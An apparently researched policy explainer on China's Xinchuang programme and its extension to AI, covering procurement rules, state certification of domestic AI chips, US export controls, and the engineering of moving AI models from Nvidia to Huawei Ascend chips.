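# Xinchuang and AI: China's policy of replacing foreign chips, software and models

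## What Xinchuang is and how it came to cover AI

Xinchuang (信创) is China's programme for replacing foreign information technology in government offices, state-owned companies and industries the authorities consider sensitive. The name is short for *xinxi jishu yingyong chuangxin*, "information technology application innovation". *China Tech Decoupled* (2021), by the Hong Kong research company FutureLogic, divides the field into four parts: basic hardware such as chips and servers, basic software such as operating systems and databases, application software, and information security. For most of its history, the programme covered ordinary office and server computing and aimed to replace Intel and AMD processors, Microsoft's Windows and Oracle's databases. It later expanded to AI, and the state's testing bodies approved AI chips for the first time in May 2026, according to World Trade Scanner's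 *China Localises AI Chips*, a reprint of a South China Morning Post report.

Domestic substitution (*guochan tidai*, 国产替代) means replacing foreign products with Chinese ones in any industry. It is broader than Xinchuang, which concerns IT systems in the state and in sensitive sectors. A private carmaker that replaces a foreign chip with a Chinese one is practising domestic substitution but is not taking part in Xinchuang. Officials seldom use the phrase "domestic substitution" in formal documents, but Shenzhen's city government used it in a February 2026 plan to support Chinese chips for self-driving cars. The consultancy Trivium China remarked on the unusual wording in *Shenzhen doubles down on chip substitution* (2026), noting that policymakers usually prefer softer terms such as "self-sufficiency".

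A national plan from the previous year partly fits that observation. The *Action Plan for the Stable Growth of the Electronic Information Manufacturing Industry* (2025), issued by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the State Administration of Market Regulation, refers to "self-reliance" and "independently controllable" supply chains. It also promises foreign-invested firms equal treatment in government procurement. But it includes a blunter slogan, "domestic goods for domestic use". Anyone who searches official texts only for "substitution" will miss most of the policy.

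The official name for the goal is "independent and controllable" (*zizhu kekong*, 自主可控), meaning technology that no foreign government can cut off or tamper with. The editor of DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford collection of expert comments, notes that *zizhu* can mean either "independent" or "indigenous", and interprets it as freedom from problematic foreign dependence or interference.

### The AI terms

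An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations of AI models, which are largely multiplications, huge numbers of which can run at the same time. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Huawei's Ascend series is the leading Chinese line. These chips depend on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that supplies data fast enough to avoid leaving the processor idle.

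Training uses data to make a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs are good. Inference is running the finished model for users, for instance when a chatbot answers a question.

Developers write and train models in a framework, a software library that supplies common building blocks. PyTorch, which began at a US company, is open source and used worldwide; Huawei offers MindSpore and Baidu offers PaddlePaddle. A lower layer of software lets programs use the chip itself. Nvidia's is CUDA and Huawei's is CANN, so a buyer who replaces Nvidia's chips has to change software too. *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, from the Berlin think tank MERICS, points out that developers have written most AI models so far with CUDA, which makes moving to other chips costly.

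### From early worries to the first projects

Concern about foreign computers predates the term Xinchuang. The China Project's *Made in China 2025 is back, with a new name* traces the concept to a 2006 government science plan, when companies such as IBM, Oracle and Dell EMC dominated Chinese IT infrastructure and databases. FutureLogic dates the term to March 2016, when dozens of Chinese IT companies, universities and research centres founded a working committee under that name in Beijing. The committee's stated purposes were orderly competition, shared standards and shared resources, and did not explicitly include self-reliance.

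In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, revealed that American authorities had hacked into Chinese mobile communications, universities and private companies. The disclosures strengthened Xi Jinping's resolve to use trusted Chinese technology, according to the Wall Street Journal article *China Intensifies Push to 'Delete America' From Its Technology* (Lin, 2024). By 2014 Beijing had policies encouraging government bodies to install Chinese-made computers with Chinese processors, operating systems and office software. Bloomberg reported that year that Beijing aimed to purge most foreign technology from banks, the military, government agencies and state-owned enterprises by 2020.

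That did not happen. In 2021 FutureLogic still put Microsoft's share of desktop and server operating systems in China at nearly 90 percent. The figure includes private buyers, so it does not measure the state's own progress, but it shows how little the earlier drives had changed. The Chinese products were part of the problem. One local official told Lin that in 2016 it took a whole day to open and close a spreadsheet on KylinOS, a Chinese operating system. The official compared a recent version to Windows 7, which Microsoft released in 2009.

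The United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, in April 2018 and brought it close to collapse. Restrictions on Huawei followed in 2019. That year the Communist Party's Central Office ordered state offices and public institutions to move away from foreign hardware and software, the Financial Times reported. The brokerage China Securities inferred from government requests and clients' budgets that state agencies would replace 30 percent of their hardware in 2020, 50 percent in 2021 and the last 20 percent in 2022, according to Bloomberg's *China Could Replace 20 Million Computers in 3 Years* (2019).

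The first projects under the Xinchuang name came in July 2020. According to an industry count cited by The China Project, government Xinchuang contracts totaled 199 million yuan from 2011 to 2018 and 27.92 billion yuan (about $4 billion) in 2020, then fell to 18.45 billion yuan for January 2021 to November 2022. China Securities had expected 2021 to be the biggest year, so either the buying came early or the count left out much of it.

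Brokers and vendors describe the order of the rollout as "2+8+N". The 2 stands for the party and the government, the 8 for eight key industries, and the N for everything else, including consumer markets. Lu, Luo and Chen (2025) call the first two groups the main force of the programme in *信创迎来发展新机遇，基础软件替换空间广阔*, a Dongguan Securities research note. Lists of the eight industries vary a little. The technology site BestHub gives finance, telecoms, oil, power, transport, aerospace, hospitals and education. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization gave a similar list when it asked companies for model Xinchuang projects in *关于组织开展 2024 年上海市优秀信创解决方案征集遴选工作的通知* (2024), naming party and government, finance, telecoms, energy, transport, health and education.

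The stages overlapped. China Securities expected finance, energy and telecoms firms to begin trials in 2020, while government offices were still at the start of their own replacement. Government replacement continued well past 2022. Shengang Securities' *信创继往开来 业绩持续兑现* (2023) describes the conversion of electronic document systems as basically complete in offices at city level and above, with county offices still to be converted.

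Lin found two tenders that show this change at the customs office in the port city of Ningbo. In 2018 the office asked for servers with Intel processors and stated a preference for brands such as Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. Five years later it asked for servers from Chinese companies, with Huawei chips inside.

### Document 79

The order to state-owned companies that analysts cite most often is Document 79, issued in September 2022 by the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), the agency that oversees them. Lin, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that it requires state companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace the foreign software in their IT systems by 2027. They must also report each quarter on their progress in replacing programs for email, human resources and business management. Officials considered the document so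 sensitive that they let senior executives look at it but not copy it.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the published text as SASAC's *Notice on the Initiative to Launch Value Creation Benchmarking Against World-Class Enterprises* (2022). The notice sets up a campaign to make state firms more efficient, more innovative and better able to withstand risks. CSET's translators note that the public version stresses in-house innovation but does not mention removing foreign software.

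Shengang Securities reported the 2027 deadline fourteen months before the Journal, telling clients in January 2023 that Document 79 obliged all state-owned enterprises to complete their Xinchuang replacement by then. Its claim is broader than Lin's, which is limited to software and to certain sectors. Two accounts so far apart in time make it likelier that some such instruction exists, though the broker gave no text to support its reading and had an interest in a large market. The secrecy Lin describes would explain why a public version of the document might omit the order, but it also makes the order hard to check. The deadline is best treated as credibly reported but unpublished, and its exact scope as unknown. Lin's sources also said some state companies were slow to replace systems essential to their core business because they doubted the stability and performance of the Chinese alternatives.

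### The buying rules for processors and software

The rules for government offices are public and much more precise. On 26 December 2023 the finance ministry and MIIT released standards for seven kinds of product. *重庆市财政局关于转发财政部工业和信息化部台式计算机等七类产品政府采购需求标准的通知* (Chongqing Finance Bureau, 2024) lists them as desktop computers, all-in-one computers, workstations, laptops, databases, operating systems and general-purpose servers.

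The desktop notice, China's Ministry of Finance and MIIT's *关于印发《台式计算机政府采购需求标准（2023 年版）》的通知* (2023), requires party and government bodies from township level upwards, and certain public institutions attached to them, to state in their tenders that the processor and operating system must meet the requirements of the "security and reliability evaluation". Other public buyers may leave this condition out. Bidders need only sign a letter promising that their machines comply. Buyers may not demand test reports at the bidding stage and instead check the goods on delivery.

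The evaluation is a state test, which the press also calls Anke certification, from *anquan kekao*, "secure and reliable". The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center published its trial guide to the test in July 2023 and the first results that December, on the same day as the buying standards (Yan, Fu and Huang, *软硬件政府采购需求标准正式落地，信创工程将加快推进*, Ping An Securities, 2023). The results covered processors, operating systems and databases, and each approval lasts three years. Reuters checked the lists and found only Chinese companies on them, according to *China bans use of Intel and AMD chips in govt PCs* (Business Today, 2024). To be listed, a foreign chipmaker would have to hand over its complete development documentation and code, according to *Beijing reportedly doesn't want Intel, AMD or Microsoft on its government computers* (Lim, Fortune, 2024). These lists are separate from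 the Xinchuang catalogue, a mostly unpublished list of approved suppliers that reports attribute to MIIT.

Foreign readers learned of the rules in March 2024 from a Financial Times report, *Beijing blocks use of Intel and AMD chips in government computers* (McMorrow, Liu and Liu, 2024). "Blocks" overstates the policy. The central government's specification for bulk desktop purchases that year, *中央国家机关台式计算机批量集中采购配置标准* (2024), permits seven configurations, each with a price cap of 5,000 yuan. Six use Chinese processors: Loongson, Phytium, Zhaoxin, Huawei's Kunpeng, Hygon and Sunway. The seventh uses Intel or AMD, and offices that choose it must satisfy unspecified "management requirements". The news site Verdict likewise reported that offices could buy foreign processors and Windows with extra registration and an explanation. The exception still seems to matter, since Chinese processors made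 up 61 percent of public-sector desktop purchases in 2025, according to the consultancy Sinolytics, against roughly 20 percent of the whole market.

A chip that counts as Chinese and is approved for government use can still rely on foreign technology. Zhaoxin and Hygon chips use x86, the instruction set of Intel and AMD, while Phytium and Huawei build on designs licensed from the British company Arm. According to FutureLogic, only Loongson and Sunway have their own instruction sets, and the software available for both is at a very early stage. The authorities later extended this system of state testing and published lists to AI chips, again with three-year approvals.

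### US export controls, October 2022 to November 2026

In October 2022, a month after Document 79, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips, and the equipment to make them, to China. A second rule, in force from 17 November 2023, kept those requirements and changed the thresholds that decide which chips need a licence, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The rule also extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they take delivery.

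The United States both tightened and loosened its controls in the following years. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide framework for the spread of AI chips. In April the Trump administration imposed a licence requirement on the H20, then the most advanced AI chip Nvidia could still sell in China, with a presumption that officials would refuse applications. In May BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule's new requirements.

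In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* loosened policy by moving Nvidia's H200 and equivalent chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters must certify that supply in the United States is sufficient, submit the chips to third-party testing there and guard against remote use by others, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that on 31 May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that the 2023 rule on Chinese-owned companies abroad still applied.

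The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers chips that never enter China. Data centres anywhere now need a licence to use advanced chips if they supply "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS also added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US-owned buyers. It also gave chip factories and packaging firms fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls, which affects Chinese designers who have their chips made abroad.

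### The Politburo session of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, the same month as the H20 restriction, the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xi told the party's leaders to focus on mastering "core technologies such as high-end microchips and foundational software" and to build an independent and controllable system of AI hardware and software. The wording comes from CSET's translation of Xinhua's official account, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

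Specialists disagree on how new this was. MERICS considers the emphasis on AI sovereignty fairly recent, since earlier official documents still called for international cooperation. Helen Toner of CSET, writing in the DigiChina collection, was struck by how consistent the message was with what the party had said before. Both views have some support. Xi again called for broad international cooperation in AI, and "independent and controllable" was an old phrase in Chinese technology policy, but here he applied it to AI's chips and basic software together.

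Xinhua's account lists government procurement among the policies Xi wanted officials to use to support AI, though it does not mention Xinchuang by name. By then, government offices had been working under the buying rules for processors and operating systems for sixteen months.

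## How AI chips are certified and bought with state money

In the thirteen months after the Politburo session, Chinese authorities took three steps to direct public money towards domestic AI chips. In November 2025 Reuters reported an order keeping foreign AI chips out of data centres built with state funds. In December the Financial Times reported that MIIT had added AI processors from Huawei and Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, to the Xinchuang catalogue. On 26 May 2026 two state testing centres published the first security and reliability evaluation results for AI chips. The three steps apply to different buyers, and only the evaluation results are public, though press reports often merge them into one growing list of approved chips.

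### The order on state-funded data centres

According to the financial news site investingLive, which retells the Reuters report, all state-funded data centres must use only domestically made AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete have to remove foreign chips or cancel purchases of them. Officials review more advanced projects case by case. Reuters relied on unnamed sources rather than a published order, so the exact wording is unknown.

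Completion could be measured by building work, money spent or computers installed, and an operator close to the threshold might fall on either side of it depending on the measure. "Domestically made" is also ambiguous. Huawei's chip unit and many of its Chinese rivals design chips but leave the manufacturing to other companies, so a Chinese-designed chip can be made abroad.

### The Xinchuang catalogue

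The catalogue is even harder to check. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Adds Huawei, Cambricon AI Chips to Procurement List*, which summarises the Financial Times report, describes an unpublished list that several government agencies and state-owned enterprises had already received. The list gave these buyers their first formal written instructions on using Chinese chips and was meant to increase the public sector's use of them. The extra sales could be worth billions of dollars to the chipmakers.

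It is unclear how far the instructions reach. In a second summary, *China turns to domestic AI chips*, Agarwal writes that the earlier campaign against Intel, AMD and Windows extended to schools and hospitals as well as government offices and state companies. If the instructions on AI chips extend as far, the catalogue will affect many institutions that handle no state secrets.

The two summaries name companies but not chip models, and they leave open whether other makers are on the list. Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list* reports that MIIT added "only" Huawei and Cambricon, whereas TrendForce describes a group of leading companies "including" those two. Tom's Hardware notes that the catalogue is separate from the evaluation, but still presents the change from two companies in December to seven in May as an expansion, even though the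 two figures come from different lists. Nobody outside the government can say how many AI-chip makers the catalogue now contains.

MIIT made the addition shortly before 8 December 2025, when Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. It therefore cannot have been a response to that decision, although officials may have expected it.

### The evaluation, step by step

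A chip company starts the process by applying voluntarily to the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center (CNITSEC) and the National Secrecy Science and Technology Evaluation Center, which assesses secrecy-related technology. This is set out in CNITSEC's trial guide, as summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted CNITSEC Safety and Reliability Assessment Work Guide for IT Products (Trial)*. The programme now covers AI chips and printer controller chips as well as processors and basic software, according to MLex's *Huawei, Alibaba AI chips clear China security assessment* (2026).

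The centres assess the developer as well as the product. According to MLex, their main criteria are core technologies, security safeguards and long-term sustainability, and the assessment covers a product's whole life, from design and manufacturing to supply and maintenance. The more recent version 4.0 of the guide is more detailed, according to Tao Ran's *从安全可靠测评名单，看国产处理器真实水位* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology site IT168. Assessors check whether key stages of design, development and production take place inside China, and whether the maker has its intellectual property in order, can keep up supply and discloses known risks. None of these accounts gives a pass mark, and none of the criteria they describe measures how fast a chip runs an AI model.

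Products that pass receive one of three levels, with Level III the highest. All nine AI chips approved in May received Level I, and DIGITIMES's *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement* (2026) notes that no AI chip had a higher level at that point. Approvals last three years from publication, so the first nine certificates expire in May 2029. Tao expects the time limit to force makers to keep investing to hold their grades.

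The centres issued their next results on 20 September 2026, according to a company announcement carried in 中华网's *银河麒麟高级服务器操作系统V11 SP1通过安全可靠测评II级评定* (2026). They included two more AI chips, one of them at Level II. Tao mistakenly describes these results as the first to give AI chips their own category.

| Maker | AI chips | Level | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiSilicon (Huawei) | Ascend 310, Ascend 910 | I | May 2026 |
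| T-Head (Alibaba) | Zhenwu M530, Zhenwu M890 | I | May 2026 |
| Biren Technology | Biren 166 | I | May 2026 |
| Hygon | DCU-3G | I | May 2026 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | KCC-V100X | I | May 2026 |
| MetaX | MXC600 | I | May 2026 |
| Moore Threads | PH100 | I | May 2026 |
| HiSilicon (Huawei) | Ascend 950 | II | September 2026 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | M100 | I | September 2026 |

"Ascend 910" in the table is a product line that includes the 910C, and press accounts of the results do not specify a variant. The May and September grades may also come from different tests. The South China Morning Post report reprinted by World Trade Scanner refers to version 3.0 of the requirements in May, whereas Tao discusses the September results in terms of version 4.0. The Ascend 950's higher level could reflect better documentation of the chip, a change in the standard or both.

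### Why Cambricon's absence is not a failure

Cambricon, often called "China's Nvidia", was missing from the May list, along with Enflame and Baidu's chip unit Kunlunxin (Li, 2026, *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List, Naming Huawei and Alibaba*). The centres announce the products that pass, so an outsider cannot tell whether these companies' chips failed, were still being tested or were never submitted.

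An anonymous person familiar with the matter told the South China Morning Post that each company decides whether to submit its products, since different chips are aimed at different markets. The newspaper belongs to Alibaba, which had two chips on the list, but the published guide also makes application voluntary.

Kunlunxin and Cambricon were both conspicuously absent in May, but four months later Kunlunxin had a Level I chip. Cambricon is not among the AI chip makers that Tao names from the September results, and the reason is unknown. Cambricon's reported place in the Xinchuang catalogue suggests that the authorities did not consider it unfit to supply the state.

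Absence can still be costly. The same anonymous source said it could affect a company's chances in some purchases with Xinchuang requirements.

### Three buyers

Suppose that a ministry, a state-funded data centre and a private internet company each want to run a large AI model.

The ministry has the least freedom, although its obligations are only partly written down. The seven public buying standards of 2023 apply when it orders desktops or general-purpose servers, but none covers AI chips. For those, it has the published evaluation results and any unpublished written instructions that came with the catalogue. World Trade Scanner describes the results as "widely viewed" as the definitive buying list for party bodies, government agencies and central state-owned enterprises, and reports that such buyers often require either certification or a place in a catalogue. The ministry's safest choice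 is therefore a certified chip. It could buy everything from Huawei, pairing the Ascend 950 with the company's Kunpeng 950 processor, which has a Level III certificate. A Cambricon chip would be a harder case, because the company is reportedly in the catalogue but has no published certificate, and no public rule settles whether the listing alone is enough.

The certificate's level may matter too. The commentator Tao argues that Level II opens the way to sensitive work such as financial risk control and government AI models, and that Xinchuang buyers are starting to compare grades rather than just check whether a product is listed. DIGITIMES treats Level I as enough for state procurement.

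The data centre is 20 percent complete and has begun installing Nvidia chips. Because it is below the reported 30 percent threshold, it must remove the installed Nvidia chips and cancel any still on order. If it were 40 percent complete, officials would review it individually, using unpublished criteria. The reported order requires domestic chips but doesn't require them to be certified, so the operator could switch to Cambricon's chips unless the agency paying for the project also demanded a certificate. The operator would then have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips. 3DTested's *China starts list of government-approved AI hardware suppliers* describes this problem as common in the public sector, where many computing tasks depend on CUDA.

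None of the three instruments binds a private internet company that builds with its own money. If the company accepted state funding for a data centre, the reported order would apply to that project. Otherwise it can choose chips by availability, performance, software compatibility and total cost, which World Trade Scanner identifies as the main considerations for the cloud companies that dominate the commercial market. Many of these companies still prefer Nvidia on those grounds. 3DTested reports that Alibaba and Tencent use Nvidia hardware to stay competitive, although Alibaba also makes certified chips.

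### Pressure on private companies

Private companies have less freedom in practice than on paper, because Beijing has made its preference plain. On 22 May 2026, four days before the first AI-chip results, Li Chao, a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, told a press conference that the agency was guiding developers of Chinese AI models to work harder on adapting them to Chinese chips. Li linked this to keeping AI "independent and controllable" while it developed quickly, according to the weekly industry digest *网信产业动态周报* (2026). The statement sets no deadline, quota or penalty. It is aimed at model developers, most of whom the procurement rules do not cover, but a developer whose model already runs well on an Ascend chip has one less reason to buy from Nvidia.

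Executive Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang spoke about AI at the Digital China Summit in Fuzhou on 29 April. Trivium China's *Beijing to pursue AI self-reliance at all costs* (2026) quotes the speech from the government's website: "China's AI must take the path of independent innovation". Ding argued that the country could confidently withstand "any containment or suppression" only if it took this path, and he called for breakthroughs along the whole chain of core technologies.

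Trivium China concludes that Beijing was refusing to let in Nvidia's H200 chips, and it sees this thinking behind the refusal. The United States had been open to licensing the chip since January. In March, Nvidia restarted production after receiving Chinese orders, and Tencent signalled that it would buy. Yet in late April the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that not one H200 had been sold to China.

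The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, objected that Nvidia was demanding full payment in advance with no refunds, which it considered unfair when US policy might change at any time. The US licence conditions could also have caused delays. These explanations are compatible, and a buyer who expects trouble from both governments has good reason to wait. But the passages quoted from Ding's speech do not mention the H200, so they are evidence of a general preference for domestic technology but not of an import ban.

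Trivium China considers keeping the H200 out "a huge mistake". It argues that China's AI developers already earn roughly a hundredth of what their US rivals do, and that a shortage of computing power limits their growth. Keeping the H200 out to protect Chinese chipmakers would therefore weaken the companies that are supposed to buy their chips. Trivium China calls AI developers the chip industry's "only customers". This overlooks ministries and state firms, although the commercial market is larger. Ding points to a different risk, that a company relying on the H200 can lose its supply whenever Washington changes the rules, as happened to H20 buyers in April 2025. Which risk is greater depends largely on how soon Chinese factories can make up the shortage.

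### The precedent of ordinary processors

China has already used state purchasing to create a market for domestic chips. Chinese processors account for 61 percent of public-sector desktop purchases but about 20 percent of the whole market, a gap that Xie (2026) attributes to government policy in *CPU self-sufficiency*, a Sinolytics analysis. Huawei's Kunpeng line and Hygon have gained the most because they perform better and have more mature software than their domestic rivals. Xie argues that guaranteed sales let such companies expand production and pay for research without competing directly with Intel and AMD.

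Two years after the first evaluation results, 39 percent of public-sector desktop purchases still went to machines without Chinese processors, and foreign brands remained well ahead in the wider market. State demand had raised the Chinese share of public-sector purchases, but most other customers had not yet switched. The comparison is rough because the public-sector figure covers only desktops, while the wider-market figure covers all processors.

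AI chips may not follow the same course as office computers. Cloud companies buying with their own money matter more in this market, which limits what procurement rules can achieve by themselves. But US controls have repeatedly cut off Nvidia's best chips, which gives private buyers a reason to consider Chinese suppliers. Private buyers of office computers never had that reason, because a Chinese company could always buy an Intel desktop.

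### What approval does not establish

A certificate makes a chip easier to sell to the state, but it is weak evidence of the chip's quality. Tao warns against equating a security grade with competitiveness. He also notes that building a secure cluster, a large group of linked chips that runs big models, from certified chips still takes much engineering and compliance work.

Certification does not guarantee delivery. JPMorgan found in an April 2026 analysis, cited in the South China Morning Post report, that some Chinese suppliers were meeting demand from existing stock and did not expect significant shipments of locally produced chips until the second half of the year. Tom's Hardware reports that the certified companies also compete for production slots at the same Chinese manufacturer, SMIC. A ministry may therefore have to wait whichever of the eleven approved chips it chooses.

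Approved chips can also use foreign technology. Assessors consider how much of the design and production happens in China, but the lower grades evidently allow some foreign dependence. In September the centres awarded Level II to processors from Hygon and Zhaoxin, which rely on x86. Tao doubts that a design based on an x86 licence could pass the closer scrutiny required for Level III. The nine AI chips approved in May hold a lower grade than those processors, so their certificates do not prove that their makers have done without foreign designs, tools or components.

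## Moving AI models from Nvidia to Chinese chips

A ministry or data centre that has bought approved AI chips still has to make its models run well on them. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how engineers at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute further trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a very large Chinese model, on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. With an open-source recipe, the model's own arithmetic used only 11.67 percent of the chips' theoretical computing power, a share known as model FLOPs utilisation. The team raised this to 34.22 percent by rewriting low-level routines and changing how the chips shared the work. A model of this size needs tuning on any hardware, so some of the gain would be available on other chips too. Still, a buyer who stopped at the first working version would have had only about a third of the speed the team reached.

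### What has to change

Moving a model starts with its kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a chip. Kernels written in CUDA for Nvidia chips do not run on Ascend chips, which use Cube units to multiply matrices and Vector units for most other operations. China Telecom's *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes the Ascend 910C as strong in matrix multiplication but relatively short of Vector capacity and memory bandwidth.

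Those weak points affected the training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model uses sparse attention, which draws on only selected earlier parts of a long text. *SLAI T-Rex* reports that the training routine for sparse attention took 16.86 percent of computing time, more than any other operation, and that the arithmetic units spent most of the routine waiting for data. One training step launched 206,503 kernels, about 40,000 of which only converted numbers from one format to another. The team merged many small kernels into larger ones and built an AI agent, AuraKernel, to tune the slowest ones.

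A model written in the PyTorch framework can stay in PyTorch if the chipmaker supplies a version that passes each operation to the chipmaker's own kernels. These versions can be out of date. The *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an image generator whose developers started with the vendor's PyTorch package for Hygon chips, then had to upgrade it to support current libraries and optimise individual operations with engineers from the server maker Sugon.

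Communication between chips also takes time, because a large model has to be spread over many of them. It took up 52.2 percent of device time in the Shenzhen team's first profile. Huawei's engineers faced a related problem with *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025). This mixture-of-experts model sends each token, or word fragment, to a few of the 256 specialised subnetworks in each layer. Those subnetworks sit on different chips, and links between servers are slower than links inside them. The engineers therefore split each exchange into two stages, first between servers and then within each one, and scheduled 95 percent of the communication to run while the chips were calculating.

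Numerical precision is harder to check. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition affects the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place. A new chip or kernel may add in a different order, and developers then have to tell harmless rounding differences from bugs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek's engineers fix the order of addition in their kernels, so that repeated runs match bit for bit and they can trace an anomaly to its cause. They can also compare newly generated kernels with handwritten CUDA ones.

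Finally, the system has to survive faults. MERICS reported in 2025 that Huawei's chips still crashed often and at random, without recovering. Dong Longfei, a senior vice-president of the chipmaker Moore Threads, says in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (杨, 2026) that faults matter more in large systems. One bad card in an eight-card server used to have little effect, Dong says, but it can now stop a linked machine worth more than 100 million yuan. Peng Li, chief technology officer of the chipmaker MetaX, told the same reporter that suppliers have to monitor every chip, preserve the state of the system when communication fails and then resume the job.

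### Why inference moves first

Running a finished model (inference) avoids much of this. After each batch of data, training works backwards through the model to calculate how every parameter should change. Inference skips that step, so it doesn't use the backward kernels, which include the slowest kernel in the Shenzhen profile.

Training also needs far more memory than inference. AdamW, a common training method, stores a high-precision copy of each parameter and two running averages. At four bytes each, these take up about 19 terabytes for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, enough to fill the memory of 300 Ascend 910C chips. Inference needs none of this data and can run on small, separate groups of chips, so a fault interrupts some users' requests rather than a training job that occupies thousands of chips.

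Inference is easier to move than training, but it may still run slowly on Chinese chips. Huawei's engineers found that computing power usually limits training while memory access limits inference, and Ascend chips have plenty of computing power relative to their memory bandwidth. In February 2025, the benchmark group SuperCLUE tested 18 Chinese platforms offering DeepSeek-R1 and found long delays and many answers that were cut off or never arrived. MERICS links the results to a lack of advanced chips, although the test compared whole services and could not show how much of the problem came from the hardware.

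According to *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026), Chinese chips were widely used for inference by June 2026, but Shen knew of no top Chinese model that had been pre-trained on them. Pre-training is the first and most demanding stage of training, in which a model learns basic patterns from huge amounts of data.

### Three software routes

Moore Threads offers compatibility with CUDA, so developers can reuse their existing CUDA code. This is the quickest way to attract Nvidia's customers. But Nvidia designs CUDA for its own chips and updates it regularly, so Moore Threads has to keep catching up. MERICS expects that compatibility layers will never match the efficiency of a good native system. They also leave Nvidia in control of the interface, which fits poorly with the aim of "independent and controllable" technology.

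Huawei built a separate system, with CANN in place of CUDA and MindSpore as its framework. Because Huawei controls both, it can tune them to its chips. *AcOrch* (2026), a paper on training with Ascend processors, cites benchmarks in which the chips ran faster with MindSpore than with PyTorch. But developers have to learn unfamiliar tools and redo work when those tools change. MERICS warned in 2025 that a model running on the Ascend 910B would need significant changes to run on a later Ascend chip.

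Few people outside Huawei had adopted MindSpore by then. On Gitee, the Chinese code-sharing site where Huawei develops it, a search for MindSpore returned 684 results, compared with more than 10,000 for PyTorch. Baidu's PaddlePaddle, released in 2016, did better in industry, helped by pretrained models for common industrial tasks. Huawei has since made CANN open source, and one of its managers put the number of Ascend developers at four million in February 2026, according to gmt8press' *The ascend CANN completes open source and open access* (2026). That figure does not measure how many of them have moved a model from Nvidia.

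FlagOS, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is a shared software layer for chips from different makers. Citing the state-run Global Times, 정 (2026) reports in *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속* that it supports 35 chips from 21 manufacturers. Developers would adapt a model once and then choose among suppliers, which would also make it harder for Huawei to lock them in. Gao Linli of Moore Threads told 杨 that adapting to one company after another costs developers too much, and that the industry wants a single set of code for all domestic hardware. However, someone still has to write fast kernels for each chip, and "supports" can mean anything from merely running a model to running it well.

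The routes for moving models to Chinese chips are starting to converge on software compatibility. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a US House committee that Huawei's Ascend 950PR marks a notable shift towards compatibility with CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, which should make switching easier. Xiang Ligang, who heads a telecom industry association, also said developers are turning to compatibility layers, according to an article published by the World Internet Conference.

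Huawei continues to support PyTorch because most developers would not buy an Ascend system if they first had to rewrite everything in MindSpore. It joined the PyTorch Foundation in 2023 as a premier member and writes extensions that let PyTorch use Ascend chips. The political risk of relying on PyTorch is small, since its licence is permissive and MERICS thinks the US government is unlikely to be able to cut China off from it. Huawei's own Pangu team used Megatron, an open-source training library that began at Nvidia.

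### Linking many weaker chips

Chan expects individual Chinese chips to remain well behind Nvidia's newest in speed, memory capacity and memory bandwidth. Huawei compensates by using more chips. The 910C is two 910B dies in one package, and the CloudMatrix 384 links 384 910C chips with connections fast enough for them to work almost as one computer. Chinese companies call such systems "supernodes".

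At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, Huawei exhibited a physical Ascend 950 supernode for the first time. 杨 reports that it had 1,024 chips and could reach 1 exaflop, or a billion billion calculations a second, in the 8-bit format FP8, and twice that in the less precise FP4. That is about one petaflop per chip in FP8. These are presumably peak figures, and real work achieves only part of the peak. The Shenzhen team, for example, reached 34 percent of it on the older 910C.

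The approach uses a lot of electricity. Dong of Moore Threads says a supernode can draw up to 400 kilowatts and a single dense cabinet 48 kilowatts, compared with 6 for an ordinary Chinese cabinet two or three years earlier. Chan notes that Huawei's systems are less power-efficient than comparable American ones. China has abundant and subsidised energy, so it can meet this demand more easily than most countries.

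### Models on Chinese chips

| Model | Parameters (active per token) | Chinese chips | Stages on those chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE (Huawei) | 718 billion (39 billion) | About 6,000 Ascend | All training stages |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | Ascend | Inference tests; post-training by the Shenzhen team |
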